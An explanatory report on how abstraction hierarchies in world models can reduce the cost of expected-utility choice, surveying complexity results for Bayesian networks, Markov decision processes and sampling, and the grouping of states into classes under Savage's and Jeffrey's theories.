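# Abstraction hierarchies in world models and the cost of expected-utility choice

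## Expected-utility choice and the cost of computing it

An abstraction hierarchy groups things into classes, and those classes into more general ones. For example, pneumonia is a lung infection, a lung infection is an infection, and an infection is an illness. Such hierarchies matter to decision theory because they can reduce the computation needed to make a choice. On the standard account of rational choice, an agent (a person, organisation or machine) should take the option with the highest expected utility. The most literal way to find that option is to check every option against every possible state of the world, which no agent can finish in a world of realistic size. An agent that reasons about classes first, and about their members only where it has to, may still find that option or one nearly as good.

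### Options, states and the formula

An option is something the agent can do; many texts call it an act. A state is a way the world may be that the agent does not control and that bears on how the option turns out. Exactly one state is the true one. The agent usually does not know which, so it gives each state a probability, a number between 0 and 1 that measures its confidence, and these numbers add up to 1. Taking a given option in a given state leads to an outcome, and the utility of that outcome is a number for how strongly the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an option *a* is then

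EU(a) = Σ p(s|a) · u(a, s)

where the sum runs over all states *s*, p(s|a) is the probability of *s* supposing that the agent takes *a*, and u(a, s) is the utility of taking *a* in *s*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying it has utility 5 in either weather, while going without has utility 0 in the rain and 10 in the dry. Taking the umbrella therefore has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities were instead 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking dry without it, the outcomes would be ranked in the same order. But taking the umbrella would have expected utility 4 and leaving it 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The choice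 depends on the size of the gaps between utilities as well as the ranking of outcomes, so a method that blurs those gaps to save effort can change the choice.

Philosophers disagree about what "supposing" means. Richard Jeffrey read p(s|a) as an ordinary conditional probability, so that taking an option can be evidence about the state. Leonard Savage used the unconditional probability of the state. The two readings agree whenever options are probabilistically independent of states and each option fixes one outcome in each state. They differ in puzzles such as Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has already filled a box according to a forecast of the agent's choice.

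The probabilities and outcomes come from the agent's world model, its representation of how the world may be and how its actions would change it. *World model*, a wiki page in agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are), says that the purpose of such a model is to predict the outcomes of candidate actions. It adds that a useful definition has to allow for error, because an agent typically cannot hold a perfect copy of the world it lives in. The page predicts that the world models of AI systems will in practice consist of a hierarchy of abstractions.

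The simplest alternative is a flat model, which lists every complete state separately. In the encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory*, a well-formed decision problem describes each outcome in enough detail to settle everything the agent cares about for its own sake. A complete state must therefore be detailed enough to distinguish all those outcomes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), which covers rivals to expected utility theory, lists four challenges to the theory: infinite or unbounded value, goods that can't readily be compared, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. These challenges concern which choice is right. Even if the theory met all of them, finding the right choice would still take computation.

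### Matching the choices without making the calculation

An agent can make the choices that maximize expected utility without working through the formula option by option and state by state. Abstraction is useful only because this is possible.

A Bayesian agent holds probabilities and revises them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. In *How We Picture Bayesian Agents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) think most people imagine such an agent as a system that lists every possible state or trajectory of the world, with a probability for each. When an observation arrives, the system checks how probable that observation was under every entry and updates the probabilities. To act, it computes the utility of each action under every entry, averages these utilities using the probabilities as weights, and picks the action with the highest average.

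Wentworth and Lorell note that a Bayesian agent is usually defined as one whose behaviour matches that of the enumerating system. The definition describes a computation to specify a pattern of choices, but readers assume the agent performs that computation and conclude, mistakenly in the two researchers' view, that a Bayesian account cannot fit human beings. Wentworth and Lorell imagine a compact model built from reusable parts, and an agent that computes only the difference between its options, not their totals. They offer this as a picture and concede that nobody yet has the exact updating algorithm for large models.

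Most decision theorists intend only the behavioural claim. *Decision Theory* treats expected utility as a way of assessing the results of decision procedures, not as a procedure itself. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone walking to a shop for soap who could at any moment turn round, break into a run, check a shoelace or start humming the national anthem. Nobody weighs all these options. Schwarz replies that the principle of maximizing expected utility concerns which acts to choose and leaves open how to choose them. A settled intention to buy soap, or a habit like brushing one's teeth, can reliably produce the best act with hardly any thought, especially if the agent places some value on keeping its intentions and habits.

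Expected-utility theory can leave unspecified how an agent reaches its choice, because its ideal agent is already certain of everything its evidence entails and never has to calculate. If offered £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds, this agent would immediately answer 181 and 457, while most people would not find them in time.

Mathematical results in this area also leave open how an agent computes its choices. Savage proved that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms can be represented as a maximizer of expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that an agent can be represented this way without having the probabilities and utilities in question, since other representations fit the same preferences, including some on which the agent fails to maximize expected utility. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, the philosopher Adam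 Bales sets out a similar argument that very capable AI systems can be expected to behave as if they maximized expected utility, which also leaves their internal computation open.

Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2019), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, reject the defence that agents only choose "as if" they maximize expected utility. If an agent's choices match a model whose computations are intractable, they argue, the agent has solved an intractable problem, which is a contradiction. They are right that the agent must still do the work even if the theorist does not describe it. Their argument is weaker for an agent that faces only the easier instances of a hard class of problems, and weaker still for one that accepts near-optimal choices. It does rule out any method that maximizes exactly on every problem with little computation. An agent that matches expected-utility choice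 with little computation must be exploiting some structure in its problems that its world model captures.

In a 1955 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Herbert Simon called for economists to replace their model of an ideal chooser with one whose behaviour fits the information and computational capacities that organisms actually have. Researchers now use "bounded rationality" for a wide range of theories that take this approach.

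### Counting the work

This report measures computation by counting utility look-ups and the options or plans an agent evaluates. A utility look-up is one reading of u(a, s), for one option in one state. Each look-up comes with one multiplication and one addition, so the number of look-ups also reflects the total arithmetic. For an agent that plans several steps ahead, the number of options or plans evaluated is often more informative.

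Suppose an agent must choose one of 12 treatments for a patient who has one of 8 possible illnesses. The treatments come in 3 families of 4, and the illnesses in 3 families of unequal size. The treatment does not change which illness the patient already has, so p(s|a) = p(s). In a flat model, evaluating one treatment takes 8 look-ups and evaluating all of them takes 12 × 8 = 96, which is trivial. If the agent plans three treatments in succession, there are 12³ = 1,728 plans, and checking every plan against every illness takes 13,824 look-ups. With ten treatments, there are nearly 62 billion plans.

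One more treatment adds 8 look-ups to the single choice, whereas one more step multiplies the number of plans by 12. Computer scientists describe this difference by how the number of operations an algorithm needs grows with the input size *n*. Bossaerts and colleagues define growth as polynomial if the number of operations never exceeds *k* · *n*^*c* for some constants *k* and *c*. A problem counts as tractable if some algorithm solves it within such a bound. Exponential growth, such as 2^*n*, eventually overtakes every polynomial.

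The number of states grows in the same way as the number of plans. Schwarz imagines a robot that keeps track of only 50 logically independent propositions, each true or false, which combine into 2^50 complete states, or about 1.1 quadrillion. At a billion look-ups a second, evaluating a single option would take about 13 days. With 60 propositions it would take more than 36 years. Doubling the machine's speed would let it handle only one more proposition in the same time. The flat calculation reads each entry in its table only once, so it takes this long because the table is so large.

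The number of options can also grow quickly. Bossaerts and colleagues point out that a shopper choosing among 10 goods has 1,024 possible baskets, and that a typical American supermarket stocks more than 40,000 items. Their example of a hard problem, the knapsack problem, also involves choosing a set of items. Each item has a value and a weight, and the task is to find the most valuable set within a weight limit. This problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. When Bossaerts and colleagues wrote, it was not known whether any polynomial-time algorithm for such problems exists. Planning problems have hardness results as well, which depend on the form of the world model.

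NP-hardness describes the worst case as problems grow, and individual cases can be far easier. Bossaerts and colleagues report an experiment in which people had five minutes to solve knapsack problems with 10 to 12 items. The experimenters graded each problem by how many items a solver must choose by trial and error before a simple rule can complete the best load. The rule is to keep adding the item with the highest ratio of value to weight. About 77% of participants found the solution when the rule alone was enough, and about 7% did when four items had to be chosen first. Participants did worse on the harder problems even though they put more effort into them. The problems were all roughly the same size, so much of the difficulty must have come from how the values and weights were arranged.

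### Choices that follow one another

The standard framework for sequential decisions is the Markov decision process. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011), a survey of planning under uncertainty, uses it to bring together work from artificial intelligence, economics and operations research. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state, and a reward, which is the utility earned at each step. The probabilities and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

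That last condition greatly reduces the number of probabilities a model requires. If the world can be in 100 states at any time, there are 100^10 possible histories of ten steps, and a model without the condition requires a probability for each. With the condition, and with probabilities that stay the same over time, a 100-by-100 table for each action is enough, plus the probabilities of the starting state. Boutilier and colleagues stress that the condition is a property of the model, not of the world. Where the past does matter, a modeller can include the relevant part of it in the state, which increases the number of states.

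Even so, the tables grow quickly as features are added. The survey's running example is an office robot that fetches coffee, collects mail and tidies a laboratory. Six features describe its world: its location (five values), the tidiness of the laboratory (five values) and four yes-or-no facts, such as whether there is mail in the box. The robot's world therefore has 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 states, and a full table for each of its seven actions has 400 × 400 = 160,000 entries. Adding one more yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states and quadruples the size of each table.

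Plans also become larger and more numerous when the agent can react to what it observes. A fixed sequence of actions is as good as any other plan if the agent can predict everything exactly or learns nothing along the way. Otherwise, a plan that branches on what the agent observes may do better. Suppose the agent in the treatment example observes after each treatment whether the patient has improved. A full plan then specifies a first treatment, a second treatment for each of two results, and a third for each of four pairs of results. These seven choices give 12⁷ plans, almost 36 million, compared with 1,728 fixed sequences.

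Boutilier and colleagues remark that analysts in operations research often deal with such numbers by hand, leaving out features that seem irrelevant or defining new ones that each stand for a wide class of states. An agent without an analyst has to find its own simplifications. In the treatment example, it can group states (illnesses of one family), individuals (patients who are alike in every respect that matters), options (treatments of one family) and time steps (a whole course of treatment taken as one move). It can also separate parts of the world that have little to do with one another, such as the patient's lungs and the hospital's accounts.

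## How the form of the world model sets the cost

An agent can store the same probabilities in several forms. The form determines how much memory the world model takes up and strongly affects how much computation the agent needs to calculate an expected utility from it. A model that takes little memory can still be very slow to use.

### Flat tables, Bayesian networks and influence diagrams

A flat model stores a probability and each option's utility for every complete state. To compute an option's expected utility, the agent goes through the whole table. With 30 yes-or-no variables, the table covers 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 states.

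A Bayesian network, or belief network, stores the same probabilities with the help of a diagram. Each variable is a node. An arrow from smoking to bronchitis, for example, means that the probability of bronchitis depends directly on whether the patient smokes. The variables with arrows into a node are its parents, and no path of arrows leads back to its own starting point. For each variable, the network stores the probability of each value given each combination of its parents' values. As Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains, the probability of a complete state is the product of these entries:

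Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π Pr(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

A binary variable with three binary parents needs eight numbers, one for each combination of the parents' values. A network of 30 such variables needs at most 30 × 8 = 240 numbers, about 4.5 million times fewer than the flat table. Each additional variable adds at most eight more. This reduction disappears if variables depend directly on many others. A variable with 29 parents would need 2²⁹ numbers, or about 537 million, for its own table.

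An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with added decision nodes, which stand for the agent's options, and a utility node, whose parents are the features the agent cares about directly. To evaluate an option, the agent sets the decision node to that option, computes the probability of each combination of values of the utility node's parents, and averages the utilities, weighted by those probabilities. If utility depends on two binary variables, the agent needs only four utility look-ups, and most of the computation goes into finding the four probabilities.

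Cooper showed in *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* that algorithms for Bayesian networks can also solve influence diagrams. For a single choice, one can rescale the utilities to run from 0 to 1 and replace the utility node with a yes-or-no variable whose probability of "yes" equals the rescaled utility. The probability of "yes" given an option is then that option's rescaled expected utility. Results about how much computation it takes to find probabilities therefore also apply to expected utilities.

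### Why a compact network can be slow to query

An agent can use a network to compute the probability of any single complete state quickly. With 30 variables, it looks up 30 numbers and multiplies them. But the probability that one particular variable is true is a sum over every complete state in which it is true. There are 2²⁹ of these, which a computer can still add up. With 100 variables, the network needs at most 800 numbers, but the sum has 2⁹⁹ terms and would take about 20 trillion years at a billion terms a second.

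Better algorithms avoid writing out the whole sum. Variable elimination, for instance, sums out one variable at a time and is fast on networks whose parts are loosely connected. However, no known algorithm is fast on every network, and Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* explains that his result concerns the general problem, in which the network may have any shape and the agent may have observed any subset of the variables. Inference on some classes of network takes less than exponential time.

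The proof encodes logical formulas as networks. A University of Illinois lecture uses this formula:

(X or Y or Z) and (X or not-Y or not-Z) and (X or W or Y)

The network has a node for each of W, X, Y and Z, which are independently true with probability 1/2. It also has a node for each bracket that is true exactly when the bracket is true, and two nodes that join the brackets with "and". Of the 16 possible assignments of true and false to W, X, Y and Z, 11 make the formula true, so the last node is true with probability 11/16. None of the nine nodes has more than three parents, so the network meets the condition that kept the 30-variable network small.

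Long formulas of this type can be turned into networks in the same way. We could use a fast algorithm for all such networks to check whether any given formula can be true, since the last node's probability is above zero exactly when it can. That problem, known as 3SAT, is NP-complete, meaning it is in NP and is as hard as any problem in NP. It can also be posed as an agent's choice between a sure utility of 1/32 and a bet worth 1 if the formula is true and 0 otherwise. With four coins, a formula that can be true is true with probability at least 1/16, so the agent should take the bet exactly when the formula can be true.

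The exact probability also gives the number of cases, out of 16, that make the formula true. Counting solutions is the typical problem of a class called #P, which is widely believed to be much harder than NP. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, proved that counting is intractable even for very restricted formulas, including those that never use "not". Such a formula is easy to satisfy, by making every variable true, but its probability can be intractable to compute. Roth also showed that even approximating the count is intractable for most of these restricted types.

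A simple network structure doesn't remove the difficulty either. In *Computational Complexity of Bayesian Networks*, Kwisthout and de Campos describe networks with a layer of fair coins and a layer of nodes that each apply "or" to some of the coins. Deciding whether a probability exceeds a threshold is still hard in these networks, even when the agent has observed nothing. An agent that prepares only for the most probable state still has to find that state. According to *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard*, this is also NP-hard, even when the size of the network grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

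### Decision processes, flat and factored

The next-state tables of a flat Markov decision process with N states and M actions have N × N × M entries, according to *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*. The agent can find the best plan by working backwards from the last step. It starts with the value of each state when no actions remain. For each state with one action left, it adds each action's reward to the probability-weighted value of the states that may follow, and keeps the action with the highest total. It then uses these totals as the state values when it does the same with two actions left, and so on.

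This method, called dynamic programming, never lists whole plans. For the office robot with 400 states and seven actions, each step back takes 400 × 400 × 7 = 1.12 million multiplications, so planning ten steps takes 11.2 million. There are about 282 million fixed sequences of ten actions, and far more plans that react to what happens. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, note that such problems can be solved in time polynomial in the number of states, whether the agent plans for a fixed number of steps or indefinitely. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables.

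A factored Markov decision process describes each state with a set of variables and stores how each action affects each variable. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, use the example of building a sand castle. Two yes-or-no variables record whether there is a moat and whether there is a castle. Digging produces a moat with probability 1/2. Trying to build the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. For each action and each variable, the model stores a small decision tree with probabilities like these at its leaves.

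If having the castle is worth 1 and not having it is worth 0, digging once and then building once has an expected utility of 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/8. Building twice yields 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 7/16, so an agent with only two steps left should skip the moat. With 30 variables, the flat table for one action would have 2⁶⁰ entries, over a quintillion, while 30 trees with at most eight endings each would hold at most 240 numbers in total.

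As with a Bayesian network, the probability of a single transition is quick to compute, but a plan's expected utility is a sum over all the paths the world might take. Littman and colleagues proved that evaluating even a fixed sequence of actions is PP-complete. PP is a class of yes-or-no problems closely related to counting, such as deciding whether more than half of all possible cases satisfy a formula. Deciding whether a good enough sequence exists is harder still, because the agent has to search through sequences that are each hard to evaluate. If the plan can be any size and run for any number of steps, the problem is EXP-complete, so it is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time.

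EXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, while NP-hard problems have none if P and NP differ, as is widely believed. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues therefore distinguish "probably intractable" problems from "provably intractable" ones in *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (1997).

Complexity theory measures time against the length of the problem's description, and a factored description can be exponentially shorter than a flat one. The same amount of work may therefore count as polynomial for the flat table and exponential for the factored model. An agent with a factored model could always write out the flat table and solve that, so the hardness results don't mean that factoring makes a problem harder. They imply that no method avoids exponential work on every factored process, but some methods may avoid it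 on many.

### When the agent cannot see the state

In a partially observed process, the agent receives only clues about the current state. Its model also includes the probability of each clue in each state. The agent keeps a probability for every state and revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule as clues arrive. For the robot's 400 states, that is a list of 400 probabilities. There are infinitely many possible lists, so the agent can't work backwards through them one at a time, as it could through the 400 states if it always knew which one it was in.

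Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning in a partially observed process is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They also found that even with unlimited preparation, an agent probably could not, in general, store a usable amount of advice and then choose its actions quickly. If the agent receives no observations, the problem is only NP-complete, because the agent needs one fixed sequence of actions. Planning with partial information is harder because a good plan has to cover each observation the agent might receive.

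Dearden and Boutilier report in *Abstraction and Approximate Decision Theoretic Planning* that, in the 1990s, specialised programs could often handle fully observed processes with hundreds of thousands of states, while partially observed ones with 20 states were often a problem. Later programs handle much larger problems, usually by accepting approximate answers.

### Models written like programs

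A program-like model stores reusable submodels, so its size depends on the length of the program rather than the size of the world it describes. A hospital's model might contain one submodel of how an infection develops, with ten variables and at most 80 numbers, and apply it to each of 1,000 patients. Written out as an ordinary network, the same model would have 10,000 variables and up to 80,000 numbers. A submodel can also apply itself to its own result, so a description of how tomorrow's weather depends on today's can cover an endless series of days.

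One way to evaluate an option in a program-like model is to write out the full network and query it, but this loses the benefit of the compact program, and for an endless series it never finishes. The agent may do better by computing only the difference between its options. For example, if a treatment affects only one of 1,000 patients, the infection cannot spread, and the patients' utilities add up, the agent can ignore the submodels of the other 999 because they make no difference to the comparison. No known method does this efficiently for every large program-like model. Any Bayesian network can be written as a program, so the hardness results for networks also apply to program-like models.

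### The worst-case results together

The table below lists the results. P, NP, PP, NP^PP, PSPACE and EXP are classes of increasing difficulty, each containing the ones before it. NP^PP contains the problems an algorithm could solve by guessing an answer and checking it with the help of a solver for PP problems.

| Problem | World model and conditions | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the exact probability of a variable | Any Bayesian network, any set of observed variables | NP-hard | Cooper (1990), reported by Huggins |
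| Count the cases that make a formula true | Even short clauses without "not" | Intractable; approximating the count is also intractable for most restricted types | Roth |
| Approximate a conditional probability within an absolute error below 1/2, or within a constant factor | Any Bayesian network | NP-hard; no fast randomised method unless NP ⊆ RP | Dagum and Luby (1993), reported by Huggins |
| Find the best plan | Flat process, state fully observed | Polynomial time; P-complete | Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis |
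| Find the best plan | Flat process, no observations | NP-complete | Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis |
| Find the best plan | Flat process over a finite number of steps, partly observed | PSPACE-complete | Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis |
| Evaluate a fixed sequence of actions | Factored process | PP-complete | Littman and colleagues |
| Decide whether a good enough fixed sequence exists | Factored process, sequence of polynomial length | NP^PP-complete | Littman and colleagues |
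| Decide whether a good enough plan exists | Factored process, fully observed, polynomial number of steps | PSPACE-complete | Littman and colleagues |
| Decide whether a good enough plan exists | Factored process, fully observed, no limit on steps | EXP-complete; provably not polynomial | Littman and colleagues |

RP is the class of problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve without ever wrongly answering "yes", while answering "yes" at least half the time when that is correct. Few computer scientists expect RP to contain all of NP. The limit of 1/2 on the absolute error in the textbook chapter *Probabilistic Inference* is needed because an agent that always answers 1/2 is never wrong by more than that.

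### What sampling avoids

An agent can estimate expected utility by drawing states at random from its model and averaging their utilities, instead of adding up every state. Drawing a state from a Bayesian network takes little computation. The agent picks values for the variables without parents, then follows the arrows, picking each remaining value with the probability stored for its parents' values. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, about 18,400 samples bring the average within 0.01 of the expected utility with 95% confidence, whether the network has 30 variables or 3,000. Sampling therefore avoids the exponential growth in the number of states, as long as the agent has no observations to take into account and can accept an absolute error.

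Observations can undo this advantage. Suppose the agent learns that a formula about 100 coin flips is true, and only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible outcomes makes it true. If the agent simulates the flips and discards every sample that conflicts with the observation, it will almost never keep one. Dagum and Luby showed that no efficient method can solve this problem for every network unless NP is contained in RP. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* adds that several looser standards of accuracy, which researchers adopted in the hope of faster counting, don't make counting efficient either.

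Huggins also reports an encouraging 1997 result by Dagum and Luby. Each value of a variable has a highest and a lowest probability across the possible combinations of its parents' values. If the largest ratio of highest to lowest in the network grows no faster than a polynomial in the network's size, a randomised algorithm can approximate conditional probabilities within a chosen factor in polynomial time. The networks built from logical formulas don't meet this condition because their "and" and "or" nodes have probabilities of 0 and 1. Huggins concludes that inference is hard because of near-certain connections between variables.

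Rare states with extreme utilities cause a different problem. Suppose an option has utility 1 except in a disaster, which has a probability of one in a million and a utility of −10 million. Its expected utility is about −9, so an agent with a safe alternative worth 0 should refuse it. With 18,400 samples, the agent has a 98% chance of seeing no disaster, in which case it will estimate the expected utility at 1 and accept. If it sees one disaster, its estimate drops to about −540. It would need roughly 100 million samples to bring the typical error down to 1.

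The agent can reach the same accuracy with far fewer samples, about 120, if it deliberately draws the disaster in, say, half of them and gives each disaster a correspondingly small weight to correct for this. This technique, called importance sampling, requires the agent to know in advance which states are disastrous and how probable they are.

Sampling states also doesn't reduce the number of options, and sampling options is a poor way to find the best one. Bossaerts and colleagues describe a knapsack problem with ten items in which only 82 combinations fill the knapsack. They say that 30 random draws have about a 5% chance of finding the best combination, and that a 95% chance takes about 400 draws. With one chance in 82 per draw, the correct figures are about 31% and 244. Their conclusion still holds, because listing all 82 combinations is certain to find the best. People in their experiments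 began by favouring items with a high ratio of value to weight rather than searching at random, and many then revised their selection more systematically.

### Intractability as an objection to Savage's axioms

Savage's first axiom requires the agent to rank every pair of acts consistently, so that all the acts form a single order. Bossaerts and colleagues argue that in many, if not most, decision situations, neither people nor machines can do this.

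An agent that maximizes expected utility may have a very large number of acts to rank. It might find the best act without ranking the others, but many economic decisions contain a knapsack problem or something equally hard, so no known method finds it quickly in every case. The agent must also keep its beliefs consistent with Bayes' rule, which is NP-hard in general even if approximate probabilities are enough. If the agent fails at these tasks, its preferences violate Savage's axioms, and his theorem no longer guarantees that any probabilities and utilities represent those preferences.

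Bossaerts and colleagues overstate how many comparisons an agent needs to rank baskets chosen from ten goods. Their figure of up to 102,247,563 is the number of ways to rank ten items when ties are allowed, whereas the 1,024 possible baskets form 523,776 pairs. The agent also needn't store a preference for each pair. If a basket's value is the sum of the values of its goods, ten numbers are enough to compare any two baskets. The knapsack argument is stronger than the ranking argument, because even an agent with those ten numbers has to search for the best basket within its budget.

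Defenders of expected-utility theory can reply that hard cases may be rare. Bossaerts and colleagues accept that people may never meet the worst case in everyday life. Researchers have found that the hardest instances of several NP-hard problems lie in a narrow range of certain features. Little is known about whether everyday decisions fall in that range, although many of the real-world instances researchers have examined were hard. The experiments with human participants don't settle the matter, because their problems had 10 to 12 items and therefore at most 4,096 combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly.

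Hard cases can also contain easy parts. *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* describes a method that finds the most troublesome region of a Bayesian network and breaks it up before inference begins. The evidence therefore supports the claim that no agent with realistic resources can satisfy the axioms in every situation, but not the broader claim that most decisions are intractable.

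Another reply is that expected utility is a norm for choices rather than a procedure for making them. This helps someone who uses the axioms to judge choices, because a standard can apply to an agent that falls short of it, but not an economist who claims that people's actual choices satisfy the axioms, since people can't make choices they can't find. Bossaerts and colleagues object that Savage's standard requires only consistency. An agent can have consistent beliefs and still learn too slowly to survive, and the axioms give an outsider no grounds for recommending a faster way to learn. This objection shows that the standard is incomplete but doesn't refute it.

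A standard is also of little use if nobody can tell how far a choice falls short of it. Bossaerts and colleagues claim that many problems are as hard to approximate as to solve exactly. This is true of Bayesian inference in general but not of the knapsack problem, where polynomial-time algorithms can get within any chosen percentage of the best value.

One ten-item knapsack example has a weight limit of 265 and a best load worth 375. If the agent adds items in descending order of value per unit of weight until the next one doesn't fit, its load is worth 322. If it could also take a fraction of that next item, it would reach 380.8, and no load of whole items can be worth more than that. The agent therefore knows, without finding the best load, that it has at least 84% of the best possible value. An agent whose world model is an arbitrary Bayesian network has no such quick and reliable bound.

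## Grouping states of the world into classes

An agent can shorten its table by treating several states as one. A doctor who gives the same antibiotic for three kinds of pneumonia, with similar results, has little reason to distinguish them. The doctor then needs only one probability for the whole class, which is the sum of the members' probabilities, and one utility. The utility is harder to set because the treatment may turn out differently for different members.

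### The value of a class

In Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, utilities attach to propositions, such as "the patient has an infection". Jeffrey called the utility of a proposition its desirability. If A and B cannot both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities:

des(A or B) = [p(A) · des(A) + p(B) · des(B)] / [p(A) + p(B)]

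Suppose a patient may have one of three infections, with probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and a treatment has utilities 80, 60 and 60 in the three cases. The class of these infections has probability 0.4, and the treatment's average utility over the class is (0.2 × 80 + 0.1 × 60 + 0.1 × 60) / 0.4 = 70. The agent can replace the three products with the single product 0.4 × 70 = 28 without changing the treatment's expected utility.

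A test result then changes the probabilities to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The class still has probability 0.4, but its value falls to (8 + 6 + 12) / 0.4 = 65. Suppose a rival treatment has utility 67 for all three infections and does equally well against everything else. The agent should prefer the original treatment before the test and the rival after it. If it keeps using the stored value of 70, it will wrongly stay with the original, even though its probability for the class is correct.

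The agent can rely on a stored value if all members of the class have the same utility under the option, or if the evidence leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. Bayes' rule multiplies each member's probability by the probability of the evidence given that member, so the relative probabilities stay fixed when the evidence is equally probable under every member. A fever that is equally common in all three infections would change the probability of the whole class but leave its value at 70. The test result in the example was four times as probable under the third infection as under the first, so it changed their relative probabilities. When evidence does this and the members' utilities differ, the stored value stays correct only by coincidence.

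Grouping also saves no look-ups on a single choice if the agent has to compute the class values first. With 12 treatments and 8 illnesses in 3 families, the grouped table has 36 entries instead of 96, but the agent needs all 96 look-ups to fill it in. If the agent then reuses the class values for ten choices, it needs 96 + 10 × 36 = 456 look-ups instead of 960.

### Small worlds

Savage discussed the same problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He contrasted the "grand world", which leaves nothing out, with a "small world", whose states are classes of grand-world states. An outcome in a small world, such as "the patient recovers", leaves many details unspecified, so in the grand world it is still a gamble. Savage asked whether an agent that reasons in the small world will choose as it would in the grand world, and admitted he had no practical test for this.

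By Jeffrey's rule, the two descriptions give every option the same expected utility if the agent assigns each option in each class its average utility across the members, using the correct probabilities. The results can differ if the agent instead assigns a single utility to each coarse outcome. Suppose a patient has a bacterial infection with probability 0.55 and a viral one with probability 0.45. Treatment X cures only the bacterial infection and treatment Y only the viral one. If "recovers" has utility 80 and "does not recover" has utility 0, X has expected utility 44 and Y has 36. But suppose patients who recover from the bacterial infection tend to have lasting lung damage, so that recovery has utility 70 for them and 90 for the others. Then Y is better, with expected utility 40.5 compared with 38.5 for X. The agent therefore needs a separate utility for recovery in each class.

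Samet and Schmeidler (2019), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, connect Savage's theory with Jeffrey's. They use "comprehensive" states, which include the outcome and which Savage's model yields once the option is fixed. They prove that if an agent's ranking of events by desirability satisfies certain axioms, then some probabilities and utilities represent it, with each event's desirability equal to its conditional expected utility. Savage's theory can therefore also assign values to classes of states, as Jeffrey's does.

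Stefánsson and a co-author point out that the desirability of what occurs often depends on what could have occurred. For example, winning nothing in a lottery may be worse for someone who turned down a guaranteed prize than for someone who had no alternative. An agent with such preferences can't put two states in one class merely because they lead to the same actual outcome, even if that outcome is fully described.

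### Utilities for events without complete worlds

Savage's small worlds are still pieces of a grand world. Demski argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that an agent can do without a grand world. He rejects the view that utility must be a computable function of complete descriptions of the universe in the terms of physics. He presents his alternative as conservative and close to Bayesian expected utility theory. In it, the agent has a probability and a desirability for each event it can think about, as in Jeffrey's theory, and these need not come from a utility function on complete worlds.

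One of his reasons is that an agent can have preferences before it knows physics. People cared about one another long before they knew about atoms, and the discovery of quarks gave them no reason to care about different things. An agent that doesn't yet know physics can't define a utility function on arrangements of particles, and an agent with such a function would have to redefine it whenever its physics improved.

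His other reason concerns computation. Suppose an agent assigns utility 1 to worlds where someone eventually presses a certain button and 0 to worlds where nobody does. No algorithm can compute this function by reading a world's history day by day, because after any number of days without a press, someone may still press the button. The expected utility of an event can nevertheless be easy to compute. Suppose the agent gives probability 1/4 to the button never being pressed, 3/8 to a first press on day one, 3/16 to day two, and so on, halving each day. The expected utility of the event "no press in the first three days" is the probability, given that event, that someone eventually presses the button, which is (3/32) / (3/32 + 1/4) = 3/11. The agent can calculate this without evaluating any complete history.

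The example depends on a convenient set of probabilities. Suppose instead that someone picks a computer program at random and presses the button on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. The agent can still compute the probability of a press on any particular day, but no algorithm can compute the exact probability that the button is ever pressed. Another objection is that one can keep the utility function and define it on coarser states. The button example needs only two, "pressed at some time" and "never pressed". Demski replies that the agent observes individual days, so its model has to represent them as well, and that an agent can always add more detail to any description of a world. The event-based theory is at least as general, since an agent with ordinary probabilities and utilities can compute a conditional expected utility for every event with positive probability.

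Demski's argument gives an agent good reason to attach utilities to the classes it thinks in, but keeping those utilities up to date can still take a lot of memory or computation. When an agent in Jeffrey's theory learns E, the new desirability of a class C equals the old desirability of "C and E". The agent must have already stored that value or must compute it from finer events. With 20 yes-or-no test results, storing the values in advance would take more than a million entries per class, one for each combination of results.

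### Building classes from utilities

If all members of a class have nearly the same utility under each option, shifting probability among them barely changes any option's expected utility. *Utility-Based Abstraction and Categorization* (Horvitz and Klein, 1993) describes TUBA, a program that builds classes on this principle. In earlier work on medical diagnosis, Horvitz and other colleagues relied on expert physicians to define the classes of disease.

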